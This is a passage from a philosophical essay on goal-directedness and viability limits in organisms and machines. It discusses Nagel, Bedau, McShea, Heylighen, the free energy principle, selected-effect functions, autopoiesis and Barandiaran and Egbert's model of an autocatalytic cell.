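|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
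| At least two independent forces restore the state | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob that hangs above a magnet |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | It excludes the control of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood separately |
| The disturbance and the response are independent | It excludes healthy organisms, because their responses match the disturbances |
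| The disturbance and the response are independent apart from the match that the system itself brings about | It admits the ball, because the match depends on the bowl and ends if someone smashes it |
| The link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | It admits a pendulum whose rubber band warms up with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Nagel's considered position, the best of the six versions, makes an exception for the match that the system itself brings about. It reflects the fact that dismantling a governor leaves the engine's speed uncontrolled. But dismantling the bowl also leaves the ball's position uncontrolled, and for the same sort of reason, since in both cases the general laws of nature produce the return only in something with the right structure. A governor is still more intricate than a bowl, but Bedau replies that you can make a pendulum as intricate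 as you like without giving it a goal, and the Golden Gate pendulum supports his reply.

Nagel himself called it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has "an identifiable objective basis", in a passage from his 1961 book that Suppes (2012) quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. Nagel observed that people before Newton thought falling stones and rising smoke were heading for their natural places, and that people stopped thinking so when they understood the physics better.

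### Must a goal be good for something?

Bedau concluded that no amount of complexity would make the ball goal-directed, because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody. A woodpecker's search for grubs, by contrast, benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

To test this, Bedau kept the ball and bowl as they were and gave them a beneficiary. In one case, an animal's organ of balance is a small bowl with a marble-like body inside it. In another, a builder puts a bowl with a marble in it on a surface to find out whether the surface is steady. In both cases the marble obeys the same laws as before, but now it has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau attributes the difference to value rather than added complexity, because an elaborate solar system could also contain something like a ball in a bowl without either acquiring a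 goal. The carbonic acid and bicarbonate in human blood are a real example. They form a buffer that works on the same principle as the one in the beaker, but physiologists readily say that the blood's buffer is there to keep the blood from becoming too acidic.

A benefit differs from somebody's interest in the result. Bedau rejected the suggestion that a system has a goal when people care about the state it returns to. Organisms that nobody has discovered have goals, and a marble does not have the goal of reaching the bottom just because a child badly wants it to get there.

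Bedau used "good for" to mean serving the beneficiary's own interests, which it has regardless of how anyone else values it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably has no feelings about water. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but Bedau held that the water is not good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off.

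A critic can reply that "good" only restates the problem, which was to explain why keeping its water supply is a goal for the plant but not for the whirlpool. Bedau answers that the plant has interests and the whirlpool has none. His only reason is that most people would agree, and he concedes that explaining the difference would take a theory of value. If that theory says that a thing's good consists in fulfilling its natural ends, the explanation is circular.

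Bedau replied that the circle arises only if one explains good in terms of ends, and there are other theories of good. Even if one does explain it that way, whether the circle arises depends on the details of the theory. Bedau also argued that if the two notions do define each other, they can still be informative as a pair, because people can grasp either without noticing its link to the other. This is a fair defence of the claim that goals and benefits go together, and it also seems true that botanists can find out by experiment what makes a plant healthy. But we can't use the link between the two notions to decide a case in which both are in doubt. Someone who is unsure whether a candle flame has a goal will be equally unsure whether anything is good for it.

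Benefit and persistence can also point to different goals. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton keep the brightness around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks this probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators. In a tank with a lamp and no fish, plankton would presumably follow the light just as persistently and gain nothing, but it would be odd to say that their behaviour was no longer goal-directed. Bedau could say that the behaviour need only be beneficial normally, but then something has to determine what counts as normal, and natural selection is the usual candidate.

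### McShea's fields

The biologist Daniel McShea keeps plasticity and persistence as the marks of goal-directedness but looks for their explanation outside the directed thing. He says a larger structure, which he calls a field, surrounds and guides it. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is in a region where the sugar concentration rises in one direction. When it tumbles off course it is still in that region, so the sugar can still guide it back. Because the field is much bigger than the bacterium, the bacterium can start almost anywhere in it and recover from almost any error. A field of sound guides an acoustic torpedo in the same way, and a towed noisemaker diverts the torpedo by changing that field.

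This account explains well why persistence is possible and why it has limits, since a bacterium that drifts out of the gradient loses its direction. It also fits the separate loops that control body temperature, which share the warm body as their field. It explains less well why the goal is the bacterium's own, because the direction of movement depends on the bacterium's receptors as much as on the field. A grain of sand in the same gradient moves in no particular direction, and a bacterium of another species may swim away from a substance that attracts the first.

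On McShea's account, goals are objective, because we can measure a sugar gradient or a sound field without asking what anyone intends. They are also a matter of degree. Tugby cites McShea to support the suggestion that philosophers should stop trying to exclude a ball in a bowl and accept that it is goal-directed to a low degree, since it returns to the bottom only from inside the bowl.

Nagel's worry that such a concept would be superfluous seems hasty. Everything around us has mass, and the concept of mass is still useful because amounts of it differ. But physicists can compare any two masses on a single scale, and nobody has such a scale for persistence. A ball returns from further away in a salad bowl than in a saucer, but it would be strange to call it more goal-directed in the salad bowl. Comparing centimetres of displacement in a bowl with degrees of cold outside a body is harder still.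 The comparison makes better sense within one kind of system, such as between two thermostats or two species of bacteria.

### Heylighen's attractors

An attractor is a state or set of states towards which a system moves from everywhere in the surrounding region. The bottom of a bowl, for example, is an attractor for a ball rolling inside it. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor that is also far from equilibrium, and argues that this accounts for plasticity, persistence and negative feedback together. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* also compares a goal to an attractor, and its example of a body temperature of about 35 to 40 °C shows that a goal in this sense can be a range.

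"Far from equilibrium" means that the system keeps its state only while energy or matter flows through it. The six versions of Nagel's condition leave out this physical difference. The person who pushes the ball up the side of the bowl supplies the energy for its return, and once the ball has lost that energy as heat, it can lie at the bottom indefinitely. A man on a cold night has to burn fuel to stay at 37 °C, even if nothing disturbs him. Heylighen's condition excludes the ball, the ordinary pendulum and the beaker of buffer. It also excludes a corpse at room temperature, although Ashby's definition of stability applied to both the dead mouse and the living one.

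On this account, once someone has chosen the variables, goals are as objective as any other fact about dynamics, because the system's behaviour determines which states are far-from-equilibrium attractors. Goals also come in degrees, since some attractors draw the system back from further away than others, though comparing these distances raises the same problem of finding a common scale. It is less clear whether the account makes goals too common. CLEA, the research centre in Brussels where Heylighen works, suggests in *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* that goal-directedness tends to arise by itself in any sufficiently rich mixture of interactions. Its companion page *A Research Story* calls survival the universal goal, yet it includes thermostats among the systems that pursue goals, even though a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room and does nothing to keep itself in existence.

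The pendulum of a grandfather clock passes Heylighen's test, unlike one that merely hangs from a string. A falling weight gives it a small push on each swing, and if someone knocks it, it gradually returns to its usual arc. The whirlpool in the bath also passes, because it forms again after someone stirs the water, as long as the bath is still draining. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, denies that being far from equilibrium is enough for teleology and requires a beneficiary on whose behalf the system acts. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, keep the idea that a goal is an attractor, but a temporary one that the animal leaves when it succeeds or gives up. They distinguish success from failure by what the animal needs to maintain itself. Both proposals reintroduce survival or benefit, which the definition by pattern was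 meant to avoid.

If we require that a system use energy to persist, we can distinguish regulation from a mere resting state, but not a goal from any other process that keeps itself going. Some people are born with an extra electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart. An impulse can circle through it repeatedly and drive the heart at about 180 beats a minute. A stray beat may shift the timing slightly, but the heart often carries on at the same rate until a drug or an electric shock stops the racing rhythm. This rhythm uses energy and recovers from small disturbances, as the normal rhythm does, but doctors treat it as a disorder because of what it does to the patient.

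## Limits set by an observer, a designer, natural selection or statistics

Doctors call the racing heart rhythm a disorder by a standard that comes from outside the rhythm. Viability limits are also a standard, and they might come from an observer who describes the system, a designer who made it, natural selection among its ancestors, or the states it usually occupies.

### A viability function chosen by the scientist

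Someone has to say what counts as the same system before anyone can tell whether it has survived. This is the best argument that an observer sets the limits, and it was also a problem for Ashby's displacement test. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) openly accept it in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. In their theory, the scientist chooses a viability function, which measures the degree to which a system still exists.

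Their own choice is negative entropy. Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a system's possible states. If p(x) is the probability that the system will be in state x at a later time, its viability at that time is

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

V is zero if the system is certain to be in one particular state, −2 if it is equally likely to be in any of four states, and −10 if it is equally likely to be in any of 1,024. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose this function partly because living arrangements of matter are rare. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in a gut bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to one. If the probability spreads widely, very little of it can fall on the living arrangements, and the scientist can know this without knowing which ones they are.

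Kolchinsky and Wolpert use V to define meaningful information. A system's state may correlate with its surroundings in many ways that don't affect its survival. To find the correlations that do, they imagine scrambling them and check whether V falls. Some birds remember where they have hidden food, and more of them would die over the following year if they were moved to random places in the forest. Rocks moved to another field would last just as long, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be much the same an hour later. Information is therefore worth a lot to the bird and almost nothing to the rock or the hurricane. Its value can even be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

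The amount of meaningful information is the least that one can leave unscrambled without any loss of viability. In one model, a simulated food-seeker starts out knowing which of five equally likely places contains food, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Three of the places are so close that it can eat immediately, so it makes no difference which of those it is. The food-seeker only needs to know whether the food is at one end, in the middle three places or at the other end, and this takes

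(1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) + (1/5) log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits have no meaning for it on this measure.

All of this depends on the viability function, V. Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise theories that define meaning by a utility function, a score for how well the system achieves some goal, because the scientist assigns the goal. They concede that the scientist also supplies the viability function, but they think it is less arbitrary. It applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, whereas a trader's profit is a measure only for traders. A system must also continue to exist to do well by almost any other score. They suggest that scientists might derive the viability function from the attractors of the system and its environment, so that nobody would have to choose it.

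The function applies to everything, but that does not make it the right measure of survival. Freezing a mouse lowers its entropy, so V is higher for the frozen mouse than for the live one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert claim only that low entropy is necessary for survival. They note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep V high while turning into something else. They could instead use the probability that the system is in its viability region, but then someone would have to specify the region, as Ashby did. The argument about existence is better, but it makes survival a means to other ends, and some systems, such as torpedoes, achieve their ends by being destroyed.

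The suggestion about attractors is the most promising, but McShaffrey and Beer's two-molecule cell shows its limits. The cell's equations determine the boundary between recovery and decline, but not the total at which the cell bursts. Attractors can separate the possible outcomes, but someone still has to say which outcome is survival.

An observer also chooses where the system ends. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic's blood glucose and delivers insulin. Whether the information that keeps the patient alive belongs to the patient or the environment depends on which of them the device is counted as part of. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary and the timescale that maximise the meaningful information. This is less arbitrary than drawing the boundary to suit the problem, but it assumes the viability function is already given, and they leave open which of their several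 measures to maximise.

An undiscovered bacterium deep in the earth's crust will die if it gets too hot, even though nobody has ever described it. This is a hard case for the view that observers set the limits. A defender can reply that the observer only chooses the question. Once someone asks at what temperature this thing stops being a live bacterium, the answer doesn't depend on who asks or when. That seems right, but it means the observer picks out a limit that was already there.

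### A limit that serves the maker

A refrigerator that no longer cools below 12 °C is broken if its owner wants to keep milk in it, but fine if she wants to keep red wine. Nothing about the refrigerator itself determines whether it is broken, so its limits seem to come from people's purposes, and first of all from its maker's.

This view explains how a thing can fail at something it has never done. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, gives the example of early aeroplanes that could not fly. Their wings were still for flying, because the designers had put them there for that purpose. But users can overrule designers. Kingma has a kitchen implement that was useless in the kitchen, and she now uses it to scrape ice off her car windows. The view can accommodate this case by letting the user take over the designer's role, since the purpose still comes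 from a person.

When a device regulates something it depends on, it is less obvious that the limit is still its maker's. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, discusses the partly automated control centre that keeps the transmission lines of Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, the centre can instruct a power station in Snowdonia to release water from a mountain reservoir. The centre also runs on electricity, and its backup generators would eventually give out in a long blackout. It therefore helps to maintain its own power supply, which makes it look less like a thermostat and more like an animal.

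Nave denies that 400 kilovolts is the centre's own goal. People call it a goal because they want it and the centre reliably achieves it. A blackout leaves the wires and chips intact, so the centre can carry on as before when the power returns. Its computers would presumably stop below some voltage, but the engineers didn't choose 400 kilovolts to keep the computers running. If they chose another value, the centre would hold that instead.

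### A bacterium with a kill switch

Engineers can also build a lethal limit into a living thing. Researchers modify *Escherichia coli* Nissle 1917, a harmless gut bacterium, to detect or treat disease, and they want it to live in the patient but not in the sewers. In *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues (2022) gave it genes for an enzyme that cuts DNA and for guide molecules that direct the enzyme to the bacterium's own genome. A bacterium can repair a cut by copying from an undamaged second genome, but it dies if the enzyme cuts every copy. One version of this kill switch responds to a chemical that the host swallows, and another also responds to the drop in temperature when the bacterium leaves the body.

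*Multilayered safety framework for living diagnostics in the colon* describes a simpler way to make cold lethal to a cell. At 37 °C, the messenger RNA for a poison breaks down before the cell can use it. At lower temperatures the RNA lasts longer, so the cell makes the poison, which breaks the cell's DNA.

Ordinary gut bacteria survive at room temperature, so the engineers have moved a viability limit. Unlike the homeostat's magnets, the engineered bacterium dies when it passes its limit, and the mechanism that kills it is part of its own body. But the engineers put the limit there for their own benefit.

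The switch's behaviour over many generations supports this interpretation. With the first version of the chemical switch, the best guide molecules left between one cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000 alive. An hour later the population was already recovering, apparently from cells whose switches had failed. When Rottinghaus and colleagues sequenced survivors, about 80 per cent had mutations in the genes for the enzyme. They put four copies of these genes into the genome, but this cut survivors only tenfold, because the guide molecules became the weak point. They had to add more guide molecules and make other changes to produce a switch that still worked after 28 days, or 224 generations.

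A kill switch built into a bacterium is a separate part that a mutation can disable, and a cell with a disabled switch leaves more descendants. Designers therefore have to work hard to keep the switch functioning. Bacteria stay sensitive to boiling water without such work because boiling damages the parts they need to live. This difference is a reason to look for the source of an ordinary organism's limits in natural selection rather than in a maker.

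### What ancestors were selected for

On selected-effect theories, the function of a part is whatever its predecessors did that explains why the part now exists. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough definition, on which a thing has a function F if it is a copy of earlier things that performed F partly because of the features it has copied, and if it exists because they performed F. The philosopher Justin Garson uses the example of zebra stripes. Biting flies avoid landing on stripes, so striped zebras left more offspring, and the stripes' function is therefore to deter flies. Similarly, dogs pant today because panting kept their ancestors from overheating.

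The theory has advantages over appeals to an observer or a maker. It explains a present trait by past effects, so it doesn't need causes in the future. It also provides a standard that a part can fail to meet. A heart's function depends on its history, not its present condition, so a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. The sound of its beating is only a side effect, because it does not explain why animals have hearts. Garson credits the philosopher Karen Neander with separating this sense of "function" from a weaker one that covers anything a part's shape allows. In the weaker sense, a crushed kneecap has not malfunctioned but only stopped doing what it did before. For Garson, a part has its function whether or not anyone has an interest in it.

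Most versions of the theory apply only to things that get copied. Garson extends it to things that merely outlast their rivals because of what they do. A baby may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more often than a quiet one, and the piercing cry then acquires a function even though cries have no offspring. Critics object that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks their hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the competing items belong to a population. The homeostat would be a borderline case, because it keeps a setting that works, much as the baby keeps a cry that works, but tries only one setting at a time.

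### A dog without ancestors

Suppose that some molecules come together by chance as an exact copy of a dog panting in the sun. The copy's panting cools it. But the copy has no ancestors, so on the selected-effect theory its panting has no function.

Millikan accepts this consequence, denying that the heart of a human double without the right history is for circulating blood. She defends her theory as a definition of the kind scientists give when they define gold as the element with atomic number 79. The double's heart only looks purposeful, just as fool's gold only looks like gold. In the actual world, everything with such an intricate structure has had the right history.

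She goes further in *On Swampkinds*, which discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's version of the story, in which lightning turns a dead tree in a swamp into his double. The double's organs work neither properly nor improperly "except relative to an observer's interests". If his brain would make good soup, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is. He isn't tall or short either, because those words compare someone with others in his biological group, and he belongs to none. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, defends such stories against Millikan, arguing that they can illustrate how scientists reason even if they are not examples of the kinds that scientists study.

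Millikan's reply is a respectable defence of a theory of functions, but it does not help with limits. History may determine what panting is for, but it can't be what makes 43 °C dangerous to a dog today. The copied dog will die at the same core temperature as the original, because the same proteins coagulate, and a vet could keep either dog alive by cooling it. One might object that cooling benefits the copy only if it is better off alive, which is part of what is in dispute, but the fatal temperature is still the same for both dogs.

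### Lethal limits as side effects

Most lethal limits are side effects under Garson's distinction. Being vulnerable to heat did not help animals leave more offspring. Selection favoured proteins that work well at normal body temperature, and those proteins happen to unfold when the body gets hotter. Selection can move the limit, as it has in microbes that live in hot springs, but it does so by favouring proteins that work in hot water.

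There are exceptions. Kingma mentions male salmon that die after releasing their sperm and spiders that let their young eat them, and selection may well have favoured these deaths. Usually, though, a selected-effect theorist would do better to assign the function to the regulator rather than the limit. The function of panting is to keep a dog from overheating, which explains why dogs start to pant well before they are in danger. In this explanation, the danger is a fact about what heat does to dogs.

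Selection also favours traits that continue the line, even if they put the animal's own survival at risk. A vet told Kingma that the Holstein dairy cow is "bred to the brink of physiological collapse". Kingma argues that its enormous milk yield is still biologically functional, because it gets people to feed, protect and breed Holsteins, much as nectar gets bees to carry pollen. She says the same of the tumours in the OncoMouse, which scientists engineered to develop cancer. The tumours help its line continue because people breed only the lines that get them. If selection set the limits, they would lie where the line does best, which may be beyond the point where the cow or the mouse does well.

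Kingma argues that designed organisms do not differ in kind from evolved ones, because human breeding is a form of natural selection, and even a cell built from scratch would have a history, since engineers would have tried, rejected and copied earlier designs. Holm, in *Biological interests, normative functions, and synthetic biology*, thinks that designed organisms lack a history of natural selection, so an account based on such a history cannot give them interests of their own. Holm therefore prefers to derive interests from the way an organism is organised.

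Kingma is persuasive about cows and mice, whose breeding people control. The bacterium with the kill switch is a harder case, because the switch is meant for when people lose control. Engineers copy the bacteria whose switches work, but in the flask or the gut, bacteria with broken switches outcompete them. The two kinds of selection favour opposite versions of the same genes, so if both count as natural selection, the theory does not determine whether the bacterium ought to die in the cold.

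### Typical states and the free energy principle

The fourth answer defines a system's limits statistically, so it requires neither a designer nor ancestors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle as a general theory of how living things persist. The principle identifies an organism's limits with the edges of the range of states in which it is typically found.

The principle starts from surprisal, a measure of how improbable a state is. If an organism spends a proportion p(x) of its time in state x, the surprisal of that state is

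−log₂ p(x).

A person who spends 99 per cent of her time with a normal core temperature has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits when it is normal. If she spends a thousandth of her time at 40 °C or above, the surprisal of being there is about 10 bits. Her average surprisal over time is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is the entropy of her states. This is Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability function with the sign reversed, except that they consider the probabilities at one moment and Friston considers them over a long period. An organism that keeps H low stays within a small part of its state space. Nave quotes Friston's advice to "avoid surprises and you will last longer".

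An organism has no direct access to these probabilities. Friston therefore works with free energy, which one can write as

free energy = surprisal of what the organism senses + a gap that is never negative.

The gap between free energy and surprisal is the difference between the organism's implicit estimate of what is causing its sensations and the best estimate it could make. This gap cannot be negative, so surprisal can never exceed free energy, and an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low.

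This approach has the advantage of deriving the limits from a record of the organism's own states, without reference to anyone's purposes. The states in which a live animal spends most of its time must also be survivable, or it would not be alive to be observed.

A pendulum also has typical states, and Nave objects that the principle reduces living to a kind of stability that pendulums and people share. Its supporters then have to say either that goals are only a convenient way of describing things or that pendulums have goals too. A second difficulty is that a system's typical state depends on how long it is recorded. Over a century, a mouse's body spends most of its time as dust, so dust would count as its typical state. Counting only the time when the mouse is alive would avoid this, but someone would have to know when its life ends before the statistics could show it.

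### Organisms that change what they are

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer raise a mathematical objection. In the usual form of the theory, the probabilities p(x) must settle to fixed values. The system may move between states, but the proportion of time it spends in each must not change. They argue that living things have a history in a stronger sense than this allows, because an organism gains and loses variables over its lifetime, and the rules by which its variables affect one another also change. Breathing with lungs is not typical in a tadpole's record, and once the tadpole has become a frog, it cannot go back to using gills.

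They think the same is true over much shorter periods. An animal heading for its viability limits will reach them unless the way it interacts with its surroundings changes. When it acts to save itself, it changes the dynamics that were carrying it towards those limits, so the old probabilities may no longer hold.

One can reply that a changing rule is just another variable. Ashby's homeostat changed its own connections, but a single set of rules can describe the whole machine if its state includes the switch positions. This works because Ashby built the machine and could list every combination of switch positions in advance. Probably no one could make such a list for a tadpole, let alone a person.

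Another reply treats a whole life as one long steady state in which the organism moves among many smaller patterns of activity. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer answer that these moves would then have to recur at steady rates, as if everything people do were routine, whereas a person learns to drive only once and her days are different afterwards. A defender could instead require steadiness only within each pattern, which is more realistic but doesn't explain what starts the moves between patterns or what makes them go well or badly. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer do not claim to have proved that no future version of the theory could meet these objections.

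The objection is strongest for whole lives. But an adult's core temperature varies in much the same way from one year to the next, so a record of typical values is usable over that period. The record doesn't establish whether those values are also what the body needs.

### Typical and ill

Suppose a woman with untreated diabetes has had more than 200 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood for 95 per cent of the past ten years. Calculated from her own record, a reading above 200 has a surprisal of 0.07 bits and a lower reading one of 4.3 bits. Treatment that lowers her glucose to 100 therefore puts her in a surprising state, even though her usual high glucose is damaging her eyes, kidneys and nerves.

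A defender of the free energy principle could say that the relevant probabilities are expectations that evolution has built into human bodies, rather than those of a person's own past. That gives the right answer, but it means the statistics only express a standard that natural selection sets.

Alternatively, one could compare her with other people, as the philosopher Christopher Boorse's account of health does. According to Kingma, it defines normal function as the contribution to survival and reproduction that is statistically typical in a reference class. By this standard, not ovulating is a dysfunction in a woman of thirty but not in a girl of seven. But the verdict depends on the class. A deaf person counts as ill when compared with everyone of the same age and sex, but as healthy if deaf people form their own class. People switch classes without noticing when they say that someone with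 a chronic illness has been "very well, lately". The diabetic woman is typical of untreated diabetics, and any reason to compare her with anybody else has to come from outside the statistics.

The choice of circumstances matters as well. In air full of carbon monoxide, people's blood typically carries too little oxygen, but doctors still treat them for poisoning. Kingma uses the freedom to choose classes and circumstances to explain why farmed chickens with huge breasts seem unhealthy. She says people compare them with chickens in general, most of which can support their own weight. She concedes that the comparison may fail if the heavy birds outnumber the rest, because a typical adult chicken would then struggle to walk.

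## Limits that follow from a system's own self-production

A dog that formed by chance would die at the same core temperature as a dog with ancestors, whoever was watching and even if no other dogs existed. At least some limits therefore seem to come from what the dog is. Philosophers and biologists who defend this view start from the fact that an organism makes itself. A dog, unlike a boulder, lasts only because its body keeps replacing what it loses. If a thing exists only through its own activity, it can exist only in conditions that let that activity continue, so nobody has to set its limits.

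### From natural purposes to autopoiesis

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguished being useful from having an internal purpose. Rivers are useful for shipping, but he refused to infer that they exist for the sake of shipping. He called an organism a natural purpose because it is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree grows leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Its parts exist for the sake of one another and also produce one another. The wheels of a watch move one another but do not produce one another, and a watch cannot regrow a wheel it loses.

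Kant stopped short of claiming that organisms really have purposes. He thought people cannot help judging them this way, and that nobody can know what lies behind the appearance. He held that biologists should look for mechanical explanations as far as they can, but he expected no Newton ever to explain even a blade of grass without the idea of purpose. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, argued that it was now possible to go further. They combined Jonas's philosophy of life with the theory of autopoiesis, which Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana had developed in the early 1970s.

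Jonas thought that machines lack needs, and he traced need to metabolism. He described organisms as things "whose existence is their own achievement". A dog survives the replacement of its atoms, so it does not depend on any particular ones, but it must constantly get new ones. An organism whose matter stopped changing would be dead, whereas a stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter.

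The theory of autopoiesis turned this into a definition that biologists can apply to a cell. A system is autopoietic if its components continually regenerate the network of processes that produces them and mark the system off from its surroundings as a unit. In a bacterium, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of metabolism together. If either fails, so does the other. The definition suits single cells best. Weber and Varela denied that a multicellular animal is itself autopoietic in this sense and traced its autonomy to its nervous system. It is unclear what they would say about multicellular organisms that have no nervous system, such as oaks.

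Their argument for purpose has five steps:

1. An organism consists of processes that continually produce its parts, and it exists only while these processes go on.
2. The processes are precarious. They stop unless the organism takes in matter and energy and copes with what happens to it.
3. Some events therefore allow the organism to continue and others end it, and which events do which depends on how its own processes work.
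4. The organism's activity keeps these processes going, so it has the purpose of maintaining itself.
5. Things around the organism are good or bad for it according to whether they help or hinder this.

Sucrose illustrates the last step. It is a molecule like any other until a bacterium swims towards it and metabolizes it, which makes it food.

Biologists can check the first three steps, which provide a basis for judging a state harmful that statistics could not. High glucose is typical for the woman with untreated diabetes, but it damages blood vessels and nerves that her body needs to maintain itself. The racing heart rhythm sustains itself from beat to beat, but if it continues for weeks, it can weaken the heart muscle. Both judgments depend on how the parts of one body support each other, and neither requires a comparison with other people.

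The fourth step is harder to defend. Weber and Varela write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", but a process can sustain itself without having a purpose. *Living systems* makes this objection to enactivism, the school of cognitive science that grew out of Varela's work. Enactivists and the original theorists of autopoiesis both observed that an organism and its environment continually affect each other. Only the enactivists concluded from this that organisms have purposes, and *Living systems* argues that this conclusion doesn't follow.

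*Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) reconstructs Jonas's more general reasons for expecting purpose in simple organisms. Jonas argued that modern science excluded purposes from its explanations as a rule of method, not because it had discovered that there were none. He also argued that anyone who denies that purposes are real contradicts themselves, because they are trying to convince somebody and so have a purpose. And since humans evolved from other organisms, he thought it implausible that purpose began with humans. Hverven and Netland accept that the charge of self-contradiction only establishes purpose in human beings, so the case for other organisms has to rest on evolution and on what metabolism is. The appeal to evolution is weak on its own, because purpose might have appeared late, just as bats can fly although their distant ancestors could not.

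### A man falling off a cliff

Ezequiel Di Paolo also wanted to derive norms from self-production, but in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) he concluded that autopoiesis, or self-production, supplies only an all-or-nothing norm. It separates life from death, but it does not make one living state better than another for the organism. A man who has fallen off a cliff keeps producing his own cells and proteins until he hits the ground, so by this standard nothing is wrong with his situation until then. Hunger and illness raise the same problem, since a feverish dog is as autopoietic as a healthy one.

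He proposed that what was missing was adaptivity. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When its state is close enough to the viability boundary, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away. It then weakens the dangerous tendencies or turns them into safe ones, which prevents its future states from reaching the boundary "with an outward velocity". McShaffrey and Beer's condition for death uses the same outward velocity.

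A thirsty dog that looks for water is adaptive long before it is in danger of dying. The falling man is adaptive too if he grabs at a branch, and the words "in some circumstances" cover the case where there is no branch. The girl who felt no pain was producing herself normally but lacked part of the capacity to adapt.

In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) thought Di Paolo's definition was too vague to use for measurement. It did not specify how close to the boundary counts as close enough, or how to identify a tendency. They also found that some modellers took the limits as given and studied behaviour that respects them, while others let the limits emerge from the chemistry but left out behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert built a model that includes both emergent limits and behaviour.

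### A cell with a moving threshold

Let A be the concentration of everything in a cell's metabolism that helps to make more of itself, and let F be the concentration of food. Two units of A turn one unit of food into a third unit of A. This reaction, in which a substance promotes its own production, is called autocatalysis. It can also run backwards, and A steadily breaks down into waste. The concentration changes at the rate

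dA/dt = FA²/2 − 0.45A³/6 − A.

The positive term is production from food, and the others are losses through the reverse reaction and decay. When A is scarce, production is slower than decay, because production depends on A² and decay on A. When A is very abundant, the reverse reaction is faster than production, because the reverse reaction depends on A³.

The concentration stays constant if A is zero, or if

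0.075A² − 0.5FA + 1 = 0.

This equation has a solution only if 0.25F² is at least 0.3, so food must be at least 2√0.3, or about 1.1. Below that level, every cell dwindles, however much A it starts with. This change in the number of steady states as food crosses the threshold is a bifurcation. When food is 1.4, the two solutions are 1.76 and 7.57. A cell that starts above 1.76 moves to 7.57 and stays there, while one that starts below 1.76 falls towards zero.

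The threshold and the living state both depend on the food level. Barandiaran and Egbert give the steady states for a food level of 1.4, and the other figures in this table follow from their equation.

| Food | Threshold | Living state | What a cell at A = 3 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | None | Falls by 0.525 per unit of time |
| 1.2 | 2.37 | 5.63 | Rises by 0.375 per unit of time |
| 1.4 | 1.76 | 7.57 | Rises by 1.275 per unit of time |

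The cell has the same composition in all three rows, but it is dying with food at 1.0 and recovers with food at 1.2. Its threshold therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its chemistry, whereas Ashby thought that an animal's species determines its limits.

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the cell's living states into regions. In the viable region, the cell survives if the food level stays as it is. In the precarious region, it will die unless food increases. In the terminal region, it will die because food cannot increase fast enough to save it.

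We can use the equation to work out how urgent the cell's situation is. With food at 1.0, a cell at concentration 3 takes about 1.2 units of time to fall to 2.37. The cell recovers if food rises to 1.2 before then, but not if the rise comes later. A rise to 1.4 would still save it until about 2.2 units of time had passed, when its concentration reaches 1.76, so the later the rise comes, the larger it has to be.

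Barandiaran and Egbert express this need as a normative field. For each precarious state, the field gives the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell into the viable region in time. This increase can be drawn as an arrow, which is long when the cell has little food and little A, and short when it has little food but plenty of A. The field provides the graded standard that autopoiesis lacked, since one precarious state can be worse than another.

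They then let the cell move. Like the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, it swims straight ahead while food is increasing and turns in a random direction when food is decreasing, though its measurements contain some random error. Behaviour follows the norm if its effects correlate positively with the normative field. In one run, a cell moved away from the food at first and turned towards it only when its concentration was down to about 2. It was then following the norm, but too slowly, and it died. Another cell went the wrong way twice and survived. The model therefore gives a sense in which a movement can be a mistake even if the cell survives.

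Nothing in the cell represents the normative field. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual" because they are facts about what would happen to the cell under various conditions and exert no force on it.

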